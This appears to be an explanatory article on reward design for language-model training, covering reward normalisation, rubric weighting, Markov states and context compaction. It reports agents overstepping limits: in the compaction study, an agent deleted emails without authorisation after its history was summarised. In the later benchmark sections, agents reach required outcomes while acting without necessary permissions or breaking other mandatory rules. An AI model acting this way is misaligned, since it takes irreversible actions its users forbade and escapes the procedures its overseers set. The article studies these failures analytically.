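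The two sides are equal because $A_k$ already contains a division by $\sigma_k$. The numerator on the right is the ordinary weighted sum minus its average, so within any one group DVAO ranks the answers in the same order as summing the rewards first. It would still favour answer D in the table above when style is scored out of 10. DVAO differs in its denominator, which makes the updates smaller when the rewards disagree. In the experiments all the rewards were meant to lie between 0 and 1, so they already had a common range.

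Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with a length limit and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. DVAO reached 42.2%, summing the rewards first reached 39.0%, and GDPO reached 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Normalising each reward separately can't fully explain GDPO's poor result, because a simpler method that also does this reached 38.8%. GDPO's extra normalisation across the batch may be responsible, or the settings may not have suited it. On a tool-use task with a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO was more accurate than summing first.

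In each of these papers, the new method did best overall in its inventors' tests, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The results support the claim that reward scales can change what a model learns, but they don't show which normalisation is best or how much the problem affects the largest models.

### What is a safe dose worth?

Rubrics raise the same question within a single reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. In one version, a judge model marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

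One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every item except the essential one of recommending a safe dose scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81. An answer that gives the safe dose but misses two important items, the steps of the calculation and some patient data, scores 3.9 ÷ 5.3 = 0.74. Few doctors would rank the first answer higher. Anyone who sets the weights at 1 for essential items and 0.7 for important ones has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that two important items outweigh an essential one.

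Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums may be "brittle". They got the best results overall by showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This removes the hand-set weights, but it leaves the trade-offs to the judge model, where nobody can see them.

The exact weights may matter less than the example suggests. Models trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 medical prompts, and models trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. The exact weights may matter little because good medical answers tend to meet many items at once, so most sets of weights rank typical answers in a similar order. A benchmark average could also hide rare cases in which an answer does well on everything except the dose.

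### The whole text as the state

When a language model writes a single answer, the final state contains the prompt and every token of the answer. A reward on the finished answer depends only on this state, so it is formally a Markov reward, even if it checks whether the model defined a term before using it. Similarly, a text record of the gridworld would still include the robot's visit to the water when the robot reached the charger. The proofs that Markov rewards can't express such rules don't apply here, because they assume a state that omits the relevant history. Such a reward still can't express goals that concern many runs at once, such as a minimum probability of success.

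The curse of history also remains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of only ten tokens. No learner could store a value for each, and a model will almost never see the same long text twice. A neural network instead generalises, responding to a new text based on what it learned from similar ones. A Markov reward doesn't guarantee that the network has generalised a particular rule correctly, so experiments are needed to check.

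Some researchers want to return to a smaller state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that a model should receive a compact description of the current situation instead of the history of its actions. A programming agent, for example, would be given the current code and not just the list of changes it has proposed. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) has a model reason in chunks of fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens. The model keeps only a short passage from the end of each chunk, so it has to learn to write down whatever it will need later. The computation needed for training then grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of its square.

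### When the agent loses part of its history

Agents that work for hours can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. A common solution is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can then lead to the same summary, so the model can't tell from the summary alone which one happened. For example, one user may have said "don't delete anything yet" while another didn't, but both summaries might say only that the task is to clean up the inbox. The agent then can't tell whether it was told not to delete anything, just as the gridworld robot can't tell whether it is wet.

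Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, software compacted the history, and the agent received a scripted request to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30.

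The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the instruction was missing. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the failure, but not all. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and research tasks. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. Keeping the user's constraints in a separate list, outside the summary, raised the figure to over 90%. The list is a form of state augmentation, and it works because the researchers knew in advance which kind of fact the agent would need.

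Other evidence suggests that the average loss is smaller. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real sessions and found that about 81% survived compaction. Compaction lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature from the program it has already written, but the program doesn't record instructions such as "ask me first". Wang and colleagues also used a harder test, in which many of the instructions came at the start of long, mostly unrelated text.

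Agents can still score well on tasks when their context is shortened. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), agents trained to condense their own finished sub-tasks matched or beat agents with larger context windows on programming and research tasks. These scores measure whether the agent finished the task, so they may not reveal that it forgot a restriction. *FoldAct* (2025) points out that training is also harder because the model writes its own summaries, so every change to the model also changes what it will later observe.

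### Graders that check only the outcome

The grader can lack the history even when the agent has all of it. The outcome checker in *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, examines only the final business records. In a banking task, it confirms that the agent filed a dispute about the right transaction. It doesn't check whether the agent first gave the customer the required disclosures, so two agents can get the same verdict even if only one followed the rules. CXBench uses a separate process grader to check the disclosures.

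*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking mandatory rules. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, the agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those successes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Ranking agents by outcomes alone would therefore favour some that break rules more often.

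Some violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had received a perfect score for the outcome. One frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the agent's instructions but often did not affect the result.

These benchmarks test models after training. They identify runs that an outcome-only reward would score the same, but they don't show that such a reward caused the violations. An agent may also break a rule because it misread the rule or never learned it.

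The missing history is usually easy to supply, unlike the missing bit in the gridworld, because the software can save the full transcript for the grader. Someone still has to specify which rules matter and make sure the grader applies them correctly. If the reward covers both procedure and outcome, the designer also has to decide how to weigh acting without permission against solving the problem. BABA-Bench's strict pass requires achieving the outcome and following every rule. Like a logical specification, it needs no weights, but it treats every failure alike.
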